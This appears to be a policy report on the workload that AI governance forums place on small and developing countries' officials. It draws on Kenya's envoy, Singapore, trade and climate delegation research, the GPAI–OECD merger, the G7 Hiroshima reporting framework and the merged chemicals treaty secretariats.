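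The best-known figures on countries' participation in AI governance initiatives come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body's 39 experts chose seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states had joined each. The seven were the OECD and G20 AI principles of 2019, the 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2023 G7 ministers' statement, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven countries had joined all of them, 68 had joined between one and six, and 118 had joined none.

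| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The seven countries that took part in all seven sampled initiatives were the members of the G7. Because the sample included a G7 statement, no other country could have taken part in all seven, however many officials it had. The count of 118 countries in none of the initiatives also depends on the sample. The advisory body left out the General Assembly's resolutions on AI, the first of which all 193 member states had adopted in March 2024. Including that resolution would have reduced the count to zero.

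The count mainly measures which governments were invited. It is good evidence that few African, Asian and Latin American governments were, but weaker evidence about how many staff governments have. The OECD principles are a partial exception. About 50 countries have adopted them, more than the OECD has members, so governments outside the organisation could join. Some that didn't may have had no one to look into it.

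The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) repeated the figure of seven countries a year later, and no newer count seems to have replaced it. A recount with the same sample would put at most seven countries in the top group, unless the G7 admitted new members.

Every member state is now invited to the Global Dialogue, so the 30 or so that sent no delegation to Geneva were absent by choice or because they lacked the means to attend.

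Poor preparation is the hardest of the three problems to detect from outside, because an attendance list doesn't show how long a delegate has studied the draft. In *From an AI Revolution to Resolution*, written for a UN University institute, Kumar describes four gaps in AI capacity: infrastructure, public literacy, science, and knowledge among policymakers. She considers the last the most crucial, and argues that a voice in the Dialogue leads to meaningful participation only if governments have the capacity to use it. This is her judgement as a teacher, not a measurement, but it fits research on trade talks.

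### Kenya's technology envoy

Kenya takes part in at least six of the main forums. Based on the figures above, participating fully in six would take all the time that about four officials have for international work. Kenya has more than 50 million people, but one person, Philip Thigo, has represented it in much of this work.

Philip Thigo joined the UN advisory body in October 2023. In March 2024, Kenya's president, William Ruto, made him special envoy on technology, the first post of its kind in Africa. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reported that he represented Kenya at the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes, in San Francisco. Kenya remains the network's only African member. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Ambassador Philip Thigo*, he also helps steer an AI hub for sustainable development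 and a coalition on digital environmental sustainability, and sits on the board of a NASA-linked Earth observation programme. Apolitical's *The Government AI 100* (2026), a list of notable public servants, also lists him as Africa director of an American business school.

*Newsletter January 2026* (2026), from Thigo's office, Kenya's Office of the Special Envoy on Technology, describes more than twenty meetings and projects in a single month. About five concerned international forums or summits, including a call on how to carry out a UN resolution on AI and the environment, two rounds of preparation for a France–Africa summit in Nairobi, and a forum held ahead of the Delhi summit. In the same month, the office worked on Kenya's national AI policy and dealt with the Kenyan armed forces, Uber, Oracle, an Indian payments company, a food trade fair and a plan to install 3,000 Nvidia chips. KBC's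 *Kenya targets frontier tech firms in direct partnerships for national AI strategy* reports that Thigo also led talks with Anthropic's chief executive in Silicon Valley.

The newsletter mentions no work for the network, which had met in San Diego the month before. This does not prove neglect, because people other than Thigo do the technical work. Four Kenyans are credited in the network's joint tests, and he is not among them. His office also has staff, including a unit called the Action Lab, but gives no headcount. Kenya therefore seems to have one very busy diplomat, a support team of unknown size and a few testers.

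The best evidence that this arrangement can influence a text is a resolution on AI and the environment, which Kenya proposed and the UN Environment Assembly adopted in December 2025. Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, calls it the first UN resolution on the subject. It asks the UN Environment Programme to report on the environmental benefits, risks and impacts of AI, so the follow-up falls to the Programme rather than to Kenya. Kenya's officials also had the advantage of not having to travel, since the assembly met in Nairobi.

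Kenya did not get everything it wanted. The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates objected to provisions on AI's environmental effects over its life cycle, and that negotiators removed references to water and energy use. Opoku nevertheless expects the UN report to cover both. Whichever account is more accurate, the cuts resulted from oil-exporting countries' opposition, so a larger Kenyan delegation would probably have faced the same objections.

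Opoku thinks other African governments could copy Kenya, and that they lack coordination more than resources. He argues that countries without a dedicated office send generalist diplomats who don't know enough about the technology to shape the discussion. Most governments could afford one envoy's post. However, Opoku runs an index that promotes building such institutions, and much of his evidence consists of seats and awards, which show recognition rather than influence. He also says little about what would happen if Thigo left.

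The envoy's office can expect more work. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported in September that talks on AI safety had gained momentum since Ruto met President Emmanuel Macron at the France–Africa summit. The office will presumably need months to turn those talks into specific plans.

Rich countries also concentrate this work among a few officials. Apolitical's entry for Evelyn Grass, head of the AI division in Germany's economics ministry, lists the OECD's working party on AI governance, the Global Partnership on AI, the AI summit in Paris and the implementation of the EU's AI Act. However, she can send staff from her division in her place.

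### Singapore's testers

Singapore has about six million people, roughly a ninth of Kenya's population, but it helped lead the network's joint tests, in which Kenya mainly translated and reviewed answers. Population is evidently a poor guide to officials' capacity, since a rich city state that pays for a technical institute can do more in a specialised forum than a much larger country without one.

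Technical strength has not given Singapore power over AI companies. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told a meeting in Delhi in February 2026 that small states cannot dictate the rules for AI systems built elsewhere. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), she thought they could still turn scientific findings into policy and help develop standards that work across borders. She compared this to aviation, where authorities set safe distances between aircraft only after research, testing and simulation. Singapore was also preparing a second edition of its consensus document on priorities for AI safety research, which could influence the discussion long before anyone drafts a declaration.

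The International Peace Institute's *Small States and the Multilateral System* (2024) recommends that small states become recognised experts on particular issues and use this expertise as leverage. It also recommends chairing negotiations, partly because other governments may find a small state less threatening. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people, is co-chairing the second. A chair gains influence over the agenda without needing an AI institute, but months of preparation like Estonia's would leave most very small governments with no capacity for other work.

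Singapore also negotiates alongside other small states. *High Level Ministerial Roundtable* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) describes how 64 small states formed a group to negotiate the outcome documents of the UN's Summit of the Future, including the Global Digital Compact.

### What trade and climate talks show about team size

No AI forum has published attendance records good enough to compare government teams over many years. Governments with few officials have also struggled for decades to cover parallel trade and climate talks, and researchers have counted their negotiators.

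In 2002 the average developing country had 3.81 delegates to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Geneva, according to the South Centre (2013), a research organisation set up by developing countries. South Korea had 18, Brazil 12 and Nigeria 10, while 24 developing members had no mission in the city. Nordström's *Participation of Developing Countries in the WTO* (2010) measured each member's activity using official WTO records for 2003. Activity was very uneven and closely correlated with a country's size and income. Smaller and poorer members were less active, most noticeably in the committees and working groups, where the substantive work takes place.

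This is the closest thing to a measurement of attending without taking part, and it fits the concern that small AI teams attend the ministerial speeches but not the technical drafting. But Nordström measured activity rather than results. A correlation with size and income also cannot show that an extra delegate would have made a country more active, because rich countries have more trade to argue about and better support at home.

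*Equity and state representations in climate negotiations* (Schroeder, Boykoff and Spiers, 2012) reports that countries sent 757 delegates to the annual UN climate conference in 1995 and 10,591 in 2009, an increase from about four or five per country to about 55. But small developing countries had reduced their teams, while most of the G7 and five large emerging economies had enlarged theirs, according to the University of East Anglia's press release on the study, *Call to modernize antiquated climate negotiations* (2012). The researchers suggested that countries consider a cap on delegations.

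More recent figures look better for poor countries. *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* (Klöck, Baatz and Wendler, 2025) analysed attendance lists from climate conferences between 2015 and 2023. Around 70 countries sent 15 people or fewer to the conferences in the late 2010s, but only 16 did so in 2023. Still, 31 countries averaged fewer than 15 over the whole period, and 12 missed at least one conference.

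Klöck and colleagues chose 15 as a rough minimum for a team that has to cover parallel meetings, talk to journalists and civil society, and sleep. They admit that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. One observer had counted at least 17 simultaneous meetings at the 2014 conference. In an earlier survey, though, 41 per cent of small island negotiators thought their country should send four or five people.

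None of these studies shows that large teams reliably achieve more. Klöck and colleagues note that size does not guarantee success, partly because delegation lists include security staff, company representatives and others who never negotiate. Tarlea and Castro, in *Who sits at the table?*, are building a database of individual participants at 58 climate meetings for the same reason. Saudi Arabia is a well-known example of influence that depends on more than team size. It has kept a skilled lead negotiator in place for years, though its oil also gives it weight.

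*Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations* (Klöck and Castro, 2022) examines whether small countries make up for their size by bringing outside experts, sending experienced negotiators or sending the same people each time. It covers 112 countries with no more than 11 million people, at 54 meetings between 1995 and 2019. The study describes these practices but does not test whether any of them changed an outcome.

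On average, these countries sent 12 delegates to the big annual conference and four to the technical sessions in between. The drop can be much steeper for larger countries. Guinea had 398 delegates at the 2015 Paris conference and Côte d'Ivoire had 338, but each sent two to the next working session in Bonn. A government that can accredit almost 400 people for Paris could surely have sent five to Bonn, so the small delegations look like a decision about priorities. This suggests that governments protect their place at the prominent meeting first and cut back on the work between conferences.

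Klöck and Castro draw on the political scientist Diana Panke, who has studied how small states cope when one person must cover several subjects. Case studies of negotiations in the EU, the UN and the WTO suggest that such states do best when they concentrate on a few issues, chair meetings, and make their case early. *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, by Jones and Deere Birkbeck, drew on the views of more than eighty trade negotiators from thirty small states and found that these states can have a decisive influence on results. Negotiators may overrate their own influence, but these negotiators also had good reason to complain about their resources.

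Some of the climate evidence may not apply to AI. A climate conference lasts two weeks and ends in a text that governments negotiate line by line. The first Global Dialogue lasted two days and produced a summary by its co-chairs, so two or three people could cover most of it. But climate diplomacy has one central process with a known calendar, whereas AI work is spread over a dozen forums with different members and papers. For a small government, preparing for so many separate meetings is therefore harder than filling seats at one. The climate evidence will apply better to the next Dialogue, which has to reach common understandings through negotiation.

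### Choosing a few priorities

A government can pick one or two forums and send nobody, or only a listener, to the others. This remedy needs no training or money and can start at once. Kenya's success with the environment resolution suggests that a government can get furthest on a subject it knows, in a forum where it already has standing.

If a government skips some forums, others will write the rules there, and its officials may not know beforehand which forums will matter. Ministers also dislike turning down invitations, particularly after years of complaining that they were not invited. Skipping forums works only if a minister has agreed to it, since a specialist cannot make that choice for them. The official should then have a short list of developments that would justify changing the plan.

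### Pooling officials within a region

Suppose five neighbouring governments have one AI official each. Working alone, each government can serve one forum well, and all five might choose the same one. If each government takes a different forum and spends its remaining 28 days briefing the other four governments, the group can follow five forums closely with the same amount of work.

Shared representation has some precedent at the WTO. The Hinrich Foundation's *How can small and resource-constrained missions be supported to participate meaningfully* argues that it gives the poorest countries and small islands access to specialists they could not afford separately, while each government still makes its own decisions. The arrangement depends on trust and on forums that let one delegate speak for several countries.

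Regional bodies have begun to provide common positions on AI. The African Union's 55 members have had a continental strategy since July 2024, which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes as non-binding guidance. Most African countries have no national strategy, and their officials can borrow from the continental one. Okolo and Raji counted 13 countries with strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and Opoku counted 16 with strategies. In South-East Asia, Malaysia used its 2025 ASEAN chairmanship to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network.

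Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, identified the limit of pooling at the Delhi meeting where Teo spoke. He said that without an agency to enforce them, standards remain strong on paper but have no impact. A regional team can draft a position or share a test, but it can't change a member's law or supervise companies there, so the national official still has to follow through.

Oxford Climate Policy's *Procedural justice and (in-) equitable participation in climate negotiations* points out that climate coalitions advance compromise positions, which may be far from what a particular member wants, and that some members have much larger teams than others. In an African or South-East Asian AI group, the countries with the most specialists would probably write most of the drafts. Joining may still be worthwhile for a government that would otherwise have no position at all.

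Sharing finished work is a lighter form of pooling. ITU reported that Costa Rica had used OECD material to develop an AI toolkit to share what it had learned with its Central American and Caribbean neighbours. Those neighbours can use the toolkit without attending another meeting.

### Travel funds and remote attendance

The UN climate convention has a trust fund that pays for two delegates per country, while the Global Dialogue has only voluntary contributions.

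A travel fund lets a government send a prepared official when it could not otherwise afford the flight, but it does not help officials prepare. If a ministry has only one AI specialist, the fund may even set back work at home, which has to wait until she returns. Klöck and colleagues therefore recommend both more money for poor countries and a shorter agenda, which would reduce the number of people each country needs.

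An AI travel fund could also improve follow-through by paying for one named official to attend a whole cycle of meetings, including the technical ones, instead of paying for whoever is free to go to the annual event. In a survey of island negotiators cited by Klöck and Castro, two-thirds said that being unable to attend every meeting had affected their negotiating position a lot. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands have spent heavily on a similar approach, sending the same team each time.

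Remote attendance is cheaper and saves travel days. It suits briefings, prepared statements and small drafting groups that already meet by video. It is much less useful once a negotiation moves into informal talks. Climate negotiators increasingly rely on informal side groups that the chairs schedule at short notice, and Klöck and colleagues found that small delegations struggle to follow these even when they attend in person. Remote delegates would find it harder still. Time zones can also be a problem, since a session that opens at 10 a.m. in New York in May starts at 2 a.m. the next day in Fiji.

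### Training officials and keeping them

More training is now available to address officials' lack of preparation. On 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue opened, a UN-supported AI Capacity Development Network began work in Geneva. JKUAT, a Kenyan university, is a founding member (JKUAT, 2026). Thigo's office has given Kenyan trade, immigration and education attachés training before their postings abroad on how AI is changing diplomatic work.

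One objection is that training takes years and trained people leave. Okolo and Raji write that large technology companies in richer countries offer salaries that organisations elsewhere cannot match, and they cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. Their evidence concerns researchers, not civil servants, but governments recruit testers from the same pool.

Even diplomats who stay in government change posts every three to four years, and they usually take their accumulated knowledge with them, according to *Diplomacy in the age of AI agents* from NYU's Center on International Cooperation. If a diplomat needs a year to learn the subject, her ministry gets two or three years of good work before her replacement has to start learning it.

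The objection that trained staff may leave is strongest against training engineers for very small governments, where one resignation can empty the team. It is weaker against short courses that teach trade diplomats to read a test report and ask sensible questions, because AI companies are less likely to hire them away and they can use the knowledge in their next posts. Governments could also lengthen postings for the few people who cover AI, at little cost. Building a pool of experts at a regional university would help too, since experts can still advise the ministry after leaving it for the university.

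None of this will produce many new negotiators before the second Dialogue in May 2027, but governments can bring in outside advisers by then. Small island states have long included scientists, lawyers and campaigners in their climate delegations, and an AI researcher from a university or think tank could fill the same role within weeks. The government would have to check who pays the adviser, and someone in the ministry would still need to know enough to disagree with the advice.

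### AI-made meeting reports

An official who can't attend a meeting needs to know what happened there. Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats and runs the Digital Watch website, used AI to produce reports on sessions at the Delhi summit soon after they took place. Digital Watch's *2027 Geneva AI Summit* presents this as using AI to improve discussions about AI. The report on the hour-long session with Teo and Gobind has a summary, a list of speakers, their agreements and disagreements, and a full transcript. An official who missed the session could get the main points in ten minutes.

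The report also contains errors. It calls the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, "Dick Schuh" and gives Gobind the title of his Singaporean counterpart. It lists the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, a second time as "Matthias Korman", although it notes that this is probably the same man. An experienced diplomat would spot these mistakes but would have much more trouble noticing if the report had left out a reservation from a minister's position, so anyone who intends to quote a government should check the transcript and, if possible, the recording.

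Such reports cover public sessions, but the organisers of this one also ran closed workshops in Delhi. A country that sent nobody to them has to ask a friendly delegation what people said.

AI could help delegations more with preparation than with summaries. UN Today reports that the volume of official documents at climate conferences grew by 27 per cent between 2015 and 2024, and describes AI as a possible way for stretched delegations to process them. The NYU centre describes a hypothetical assistant that would find precedents and warn a diplomat when a draft contradicts what her country said two months earlier. It would also keep the record for her successor, which would partly reduce the knowledge lost when diplomats rotate.

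If tools of this kind cut the time an official spends attending a forum from 25 days to 15, and following up from 35 to 25, one official could serve two forums fully instead of one. These savings, like the original figures, are invented. A ministry would also need a system it trusted with unpublished positions. The tools would save less time if the delays came from waiting for other ministries. An AI assistant can draft a reply to a questionnaire in a minute, but the justice and trade ministries still have to approve it.

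## Merged and shared institutions: the OECD and the chemicals treaties

Merging forums reduces their number, which training, travel funds and regional pooling do not. Governments can also have permanent staff do the follow-up that overstretched ministries tend to drop. In 2024, governments merged the Global Partnership on AI with the OECD's AI work. The G7 has no staff of its own and relies on the OECD to collect reports under the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Both arrangements are recent, but three treaties on chemicals and waste have had a joint secretariat since 2012 and combined conferences since 2013.

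### The Global Partnership on AI joins the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) grew out of a 2019 French and Canadian plan that Science|Business (2024) described as hyper-ambitious. Governments and outside experts worked together on AI projects, with help from centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. Canada, France and Japan paid for the centres. The OECD had its own working party on AI governance and network of experts.

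GPAI and the OECD's AI programme overlapped a great deal. GPAI copied the OECD's principles word for word, and the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat while running a separate one for its own AI programme. GPAI had an expert group on data governance, and the OECD had one on data and privacy. Japan, Britain and the United States sat on the steering bodies of both, so their officials had to prepare for two sets of meetings on much the same subjects.

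The merger began when GPAI's members could not agree on a new arrangement for the OECD to host the secretariat, according to the concept note that GPAI (2024) prepared for it. The existing agreement was due to end in December 2023. Members extended it by six months and set up a working group, which initially had 18 members and met five times between January and May 2024. The group offered a choice between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and merging with the OECD's programme, and GPAI's executive council chose the merger in March. The council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object, with the extension due to run out on 30 June.

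GPAI argued that merging would cut costs and duplication and let more countries take part. Officials' workload was at most part of the argument about duplication, and the note gives figures for fees but not for working days. OECD (2024) presented the merger as a way to combine the two bodies' expertise and expressed hope that developing and emerging economies would join.

| | Before the merger | Planned arrangement |
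|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Two, both at the OECD | One, at the OECD |
| Members | Separate memberships | All OECD and GPAI countries, 44 in total, on an equal footing |
| Meetings | Separate governing bodies and steering groups | A plenary at least twice a year, a steering group about once a month, ministers about once a year |
| Experts | GPAI's expert group and the OECD's network | One expert community |
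| Yearly fee for members outside the OECD's budget | €54,000 | €20,000 at first |

Six of the 44 countries were outside the OECD, and they had the most to gain. Their fees would fall by about €204,000 a year in total. Each country's share, €34,000, is little for India but may matter to Senegal. The six would also have an equal say in the joint programme, and GPAI was arranging for their citizens to apply for posts in the secretariat. A small ministry might lose its only specialist to one of these posts, though it would gain a well-informed contact in Paris.

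Governments that had belonged to both bodies could drop one set of meetings. OECD countries that had never joined GPAI still have one set, and their officials now deal with a larger programme. The steering group cannot take decisions, so a small team can skip its monthly meetings without giving up a vote. But the group prepares the agenda and the budget, so governments with staff to spare will have more influence over what reaches the plenary.

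Experts lost some independence because they need the plenary's approval to publish under the GPAI name. They can run other projects under a related label without money from the joint budget, but governments first get three weeks to comment. These rules give governments more control, but also more proposals to read.

The merger could also work against the aim of bringing in poorer countries. A new member has to commit to the values in the OECD's AI principles, and all 44 existing members have to agree to admit it.

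The planned structure is now in use. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes a council of ministers, a plenary and a steering group supported by the OECD's secretariat, and the Canadian, French and Japanese centres still take part. The merger has lasted longer than the stopgap it replaced, but that is weak evidence that ministries spend less time on the partnership or that its work has gained depth. The fairest comparison is with the option GPAI rejected, a secretariat outside the OECD, which would have needed a new host and new funding and left governments with two AI programmes to follow.

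### The OECD's staff and the Hiroshima code

In 2023, the G7 drew up its code of conduct through the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its presidency. Because the code was voluntary and the presidency rotates, it could easily have lost its active supporters when Japan's term ended.

Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024 and made the code one of its priorities. The G7's digital working group asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* describes, and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

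Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses advanced AI can take part by filling in a form on the OECD's website about how it manages risks. OECD staff publish the answers in full under the organisation's name. They invite each organisation to update its report every year, and from time to time they analyse the reports as a group. Organisations can send in reports at any time, but the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for the next analysis.

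Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, and the OECD published their answers in April 2025, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The OECD presented a second version of the framework on 2 June 2026, at a side event to its yearly ministerial meeting (OECD, 2026).

When a company publishes a report on its practices, customers, journalists and competitors can hold it to what it wrote, but the report is not evidence that the description is true. The OECD emphasises that listing an organisation is neither an endorsement nor a certification, and that taking part does not amount to complying with any other set of rules. If a company writes that it tests whether each new model can help with cyberattacks, someone would have to see the test records or repeat the tests to confirm this, which requires the technical staff of an AI safety institute.

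Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) assessed the first round for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and concluded that documenting their practices benefited companies internally and externally. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also relays companies' accounts of internal benefits. These benefits are plausible because a company that has to write down who is responsible for a risk may discover that it has assigned no one. But the companies volunteered, and those with the weakest practices had the least reason to do so. Meltzer and colleagues also point to the framework's broad flexibility. This probably makes reporting easier for very different organisations but makes their answers harder to compare.

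For officials, the main benefit is continuity. The work has continued under Japanese, Italian, Canadian and French presidencies and through a change of government in the United States. The Seoul risk thresholds, which had no standing body behind them, lapsed under similar conditions. This supports giving follow-up work to permanent staff, though asking companies to describe what they do is much less contentious than setting risk thresholds.

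G7 officials no longer have to chase companies or publish their answers, work that needs organisational skill more than AI expertise. They still have to agree on what to ask and decide what to do if the answers are poor. Revising the questionnaire requires officials who understand how companies test their models. The framework covers only organisations, so each G7 government remains responsible for the promises it made about its own conduct.

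### How much time environmental treaties take

Environment ministries had too many international meetings long before AI officials did. In *Measuring the Negotiation Burden of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Muñoz, Thrasher and Najam (2009) counted the days on which the most important bodies of ten leading treaties met between 1992 and 2007, and the decisions those bodies took. These levelled off at about 115 meeting days and 185 decisions a year.

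An official who worked 220 days a year and attended all of these meetings would spend more than half her time in them, leaving about 105 days for travel, preparing national positions on 185 decisions and carrying out those decisions at home. The true load was heavier, because Muñoz and colleagues left out the lesser meetings. *Pardee Researchers Publish Paper in Global Environmental Politics* (2009), a summary by the three researchers' own Pardee Center at Boston University, reports that the ten treaties' main bodies met for 1,626 days over the 16 years.

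The secretariats' combined budget grew about ninefold in the same period, from $8.18 million to $75.83 million. That money pays for international staff who organise meetings and write papers, but not for the national officials who have to read those papers.

No comparable count exists for AI governance forums. Meeting days would be fairly easy to count, since most forums publish their dates, but decisions would be harder because a co-chairs' summary or a declaration of aspirations may not contain any.

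### Three chemicals treaties under one head

The Basel Convention controls the movement of hazardous waste across borders. The Rotterdam Convention requires exporters of listed dangerous chemicals to obtain the importing country's informed consent. The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts pollutants that persist in the environment. The same substance can fall under more than one convention. In 2013, for example, governments added the flame retardant pentaBDE to the Rotterdam list, although the Stockholm Convention already covered it.

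Governments took eight years to go from the idea to the first combined conferences. In 2005 they agreed to look into closer cooperation, and a working group of 45 representatives, 15 from each convention, met three times in 2007 and 2008. The three conferences adopted matching decisions in 2008 and 2009, then met together in Bali in February 2010 to approve joint services and a joint head. The joint executive secretary started in April 2011 and began merging the secretariats in early 2012 (Risby and Amador, 2013, *Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the "Synergies Decisions"*). Part of the Rotterdam secretariat stayed in Rome with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

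The merger therefore took up officials' time before it could save any. It also cost money, and donors paid for studies and extra meetings, most prominently Switzerland, which hosts the secretariats. In *Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process*, Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds (2026) think the gradual approach kept governments' support, because each stage came with a review and a promise not to raise costs.

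The three treaties remain legally separate, and each treaty's conference still makes its own decisions. This matters because some countries have joined only one or two of the treaties. The secretariats now share legal, computing, financial and fundraising staff. In 2011 the conferences met separately, in April, June and October. Since 2013 they have met back to back in one place, with joint sessions on budgets, technical assistance and other common subjects.

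### What the evaluations found

Risby and Amador reviewed the arrangements for the UN Environment Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization. The secretariat estimated that its reorganisation would save between $2.28 million and $2.55 million over 2012 and 2013. The annual saving would be about $1.2 million, or roughly a fifth of the Stockholm Convention's programme budget for 2016. The reviewers could not check the estimate against a baseline, so it remains the secretariat's own assessment.

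The reviewers thought it was too early to judge whether the new secretariat served governments better or more cheaply. The reorganisation, together with a lack of funds, had delayed the joint projects it was supposed to support. Some countries had set up committees to coordinate their ministries, though Brazil and Uruguay had started doing so years earlier. The reviewers had not yet seen any improvement in how governments carried out the treaties.

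Their evidence ends in August 2012, before the first combined conferences, so it cannot show whether joint meetings help small delegations. They also acknowledged that their telephone interviews and questionnaire poorly covered developing countries, whose officials probably had the most to say about workload. They recommended another independent review after two full work programmes.

The consultancy Moore Stephens carried out that review in 2016, in time for the 2017 conferences. According to the BRS Secretariat's *2017 Review of arrangements*, the firm interviewed 100 people, received about 150 survey responses and made 40 recommendations. Boljkovac and colleagues report that the firm concluded the benefits were clear but mainly incremental and managerial. That is a modest result after more than a decade of reform, although much of what governments had asked for was better management.

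Boljkovac and colleagues are more enthusiastic, and argue that joint agendas and coordinated papers have made participation much cheaper for small delegations, which used to prepare for several similar meetings. They give no figures, and they are advocating a similar reform of the biodiversity treaties. Some saving is still very likely, since a delegate who once needed three trips in a year now needs one. A poor country that can pay for one return flight can at least attend the meetings of all three treaties.

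A country can attend a combined conference without being able to follow it. The 2025 conferences drew about 1,190 representatives of 191 states, according to *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. That is an average of about six per state, well below Klöck and colleagues' rough minimum of 15 for the much larger climate conferences. The negotiating groups on new Stockholm chemicals and on finance both met on 30 April, 1 May and 5 May. They may have met at different hours, but a country with one delegate would have had to prepare for both on the same days, alongside the work of the other two treaties.

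### Two weeks of combined meetings

Delegates complained in 2013 that they had too little time for the substance of the treaties. They were still negotiating the reform itself, and some thought that discussion of joint administration had taken time away from the chemicals themselves. By 2015, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the joint format gave them more time for difficult technical work. After seven years of negotiation, governments adopted guidelines on electronic waste on an interim basis. Many delegates credited the extra time, which had let them settle related disputes first.

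The longer conference also spread frustration. In 2015 India, alone or with a few others, tried to block seven items across the treaties. One delegate thought tempers were worse than they would have been at separate conferences held months apart. Another long-time participant wondered whether governments had learned obstructive tactics in the Rotterdam talks and carried them over to the other two treaties, now that the same people attended all three sets of talks. The final sessions closed at about 3:45 on a Saturday morning, and a lone delegate working that late is at a serious disadvantage against a team that can work in shifts.

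Reporters collected these remarks in the corridors, and nobody can know how the same disputes would have gone at separate meetings. But the remarks identify a risk that the official savings estimate leaves out. A quarrel in one forum usually stays there, but in a combined forum it can affect the rest of the agenda. In 2015, Stockholm Convention members held the first vote in the convention's history, over the chemical PCP. Some delegates then feared that governments that had just seen their colleagues use voting would never allow it under the Rotterdam Convention.

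More time did not settle the most political questions. In 2015 negotiators failed to agree on how to deal with countries that break the Stockholm Convention's rules, and every line of the text was still in dispute when they finished. IISD (2017) reported that the 2017 conferences produced more than 60 decisions but again no consensus on compliance. By 2025 the Stockholm Convention had a compliance committee, so governments eventually overcame that disagreement.

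Domestic follow-through has remained weak. By the 2015 conference, the secretariat had received only 53 national reports under the Stockholm Convention, and governments noted the low number with concern. In 2025 they were still urging some members to submit reports due in August 2022. Almost all members had submitted their first national plans for carrying out the convention, but fewer had updated them, and several said they struggled because the list of chemicals kept growing.

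An electronic reporting system and a joint help desk make it easier to send a report, but they do little for a ministry that has no data to report. Boljkovac and colleagues describe shortages of money, expertise, laboratories, regulations and reporting systems in many developing countries. The secretariat can offer training, and regional centres can often provide it more cheaply, but national officials still have to measure the pollutants and enforce the bans.

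### Which costs a merger removes

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a government needs 25 days a year to attend a forum and 35 to follow through. Suppose also that 8 of the 25 days go on travel, registration and paperwork, and the other 17 on learning the subject, clearing a position and negotiating. A government that attends three separate forums and follows through on each spends 180 days a year on them. If the forums merge their meetings but keep three different subjects, the government saves two rounds of travel, registration and paperwork, which is 16 days, or about 9 per cent.

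If the three forums worked on the same subject, the government would need to learn it, clear it and follow it through only once. The total would fall to 60 days, a saving of two-thirds. Most of the benefit of merging therefore comes from ending duplicate work on one subject, and much less comes from handling different subjects in one institution.

The chemicals treaties share some substances and many officials, but a rule on shipping waste and a ban on a pesticide need separate expertise and separate laws. GPAI and the OECD had more in common, including the same principles and overlapping expert groups, so governments that belonged to both probably had proportionally more to gain from a merger. That gain depends on the merged body dropping duplicate projects. If it continues both programmes, officials will travel less but still have as much to read.

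Handing follow-up to permanent staff has a similar limit. The OECD can collect companies' reports for all seven G7 governments at once, and the chemicals secretariat can remind every member of a deadline. But neither can clear a national position with the justice ministry or decide for a government what it will accept.

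## Fewer forums or better links between them

Mergers save officials the most time when the forums cover the same subject, as GPAI and the OECD did. But most AI forums have no obvious partner to merge with. Researchers disagree about whether governments should aim for fewer forums, connect the existing ones better, or do more of the work in small groups.

### One body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in older fields of international cooperation. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. Few of today's AI forums existed when they wrote, so they relied mostly on historical evidence.

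Two of their six considerations favour a central body. One is political power, because a strong institution can shape rules beyond its own subject. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Without a central body, forums can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, long encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the treaty to reverse this.

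Taking part also costs more when forums are scattered, because governments pay for several rounds of travel, monitoring and reporting. This is hardest on those with the fewest resources. Cihon and colleagues add that each organisation has to find its own machine learning experts. Secretariats therefore recruit from the same small pool as ministries and institutes.

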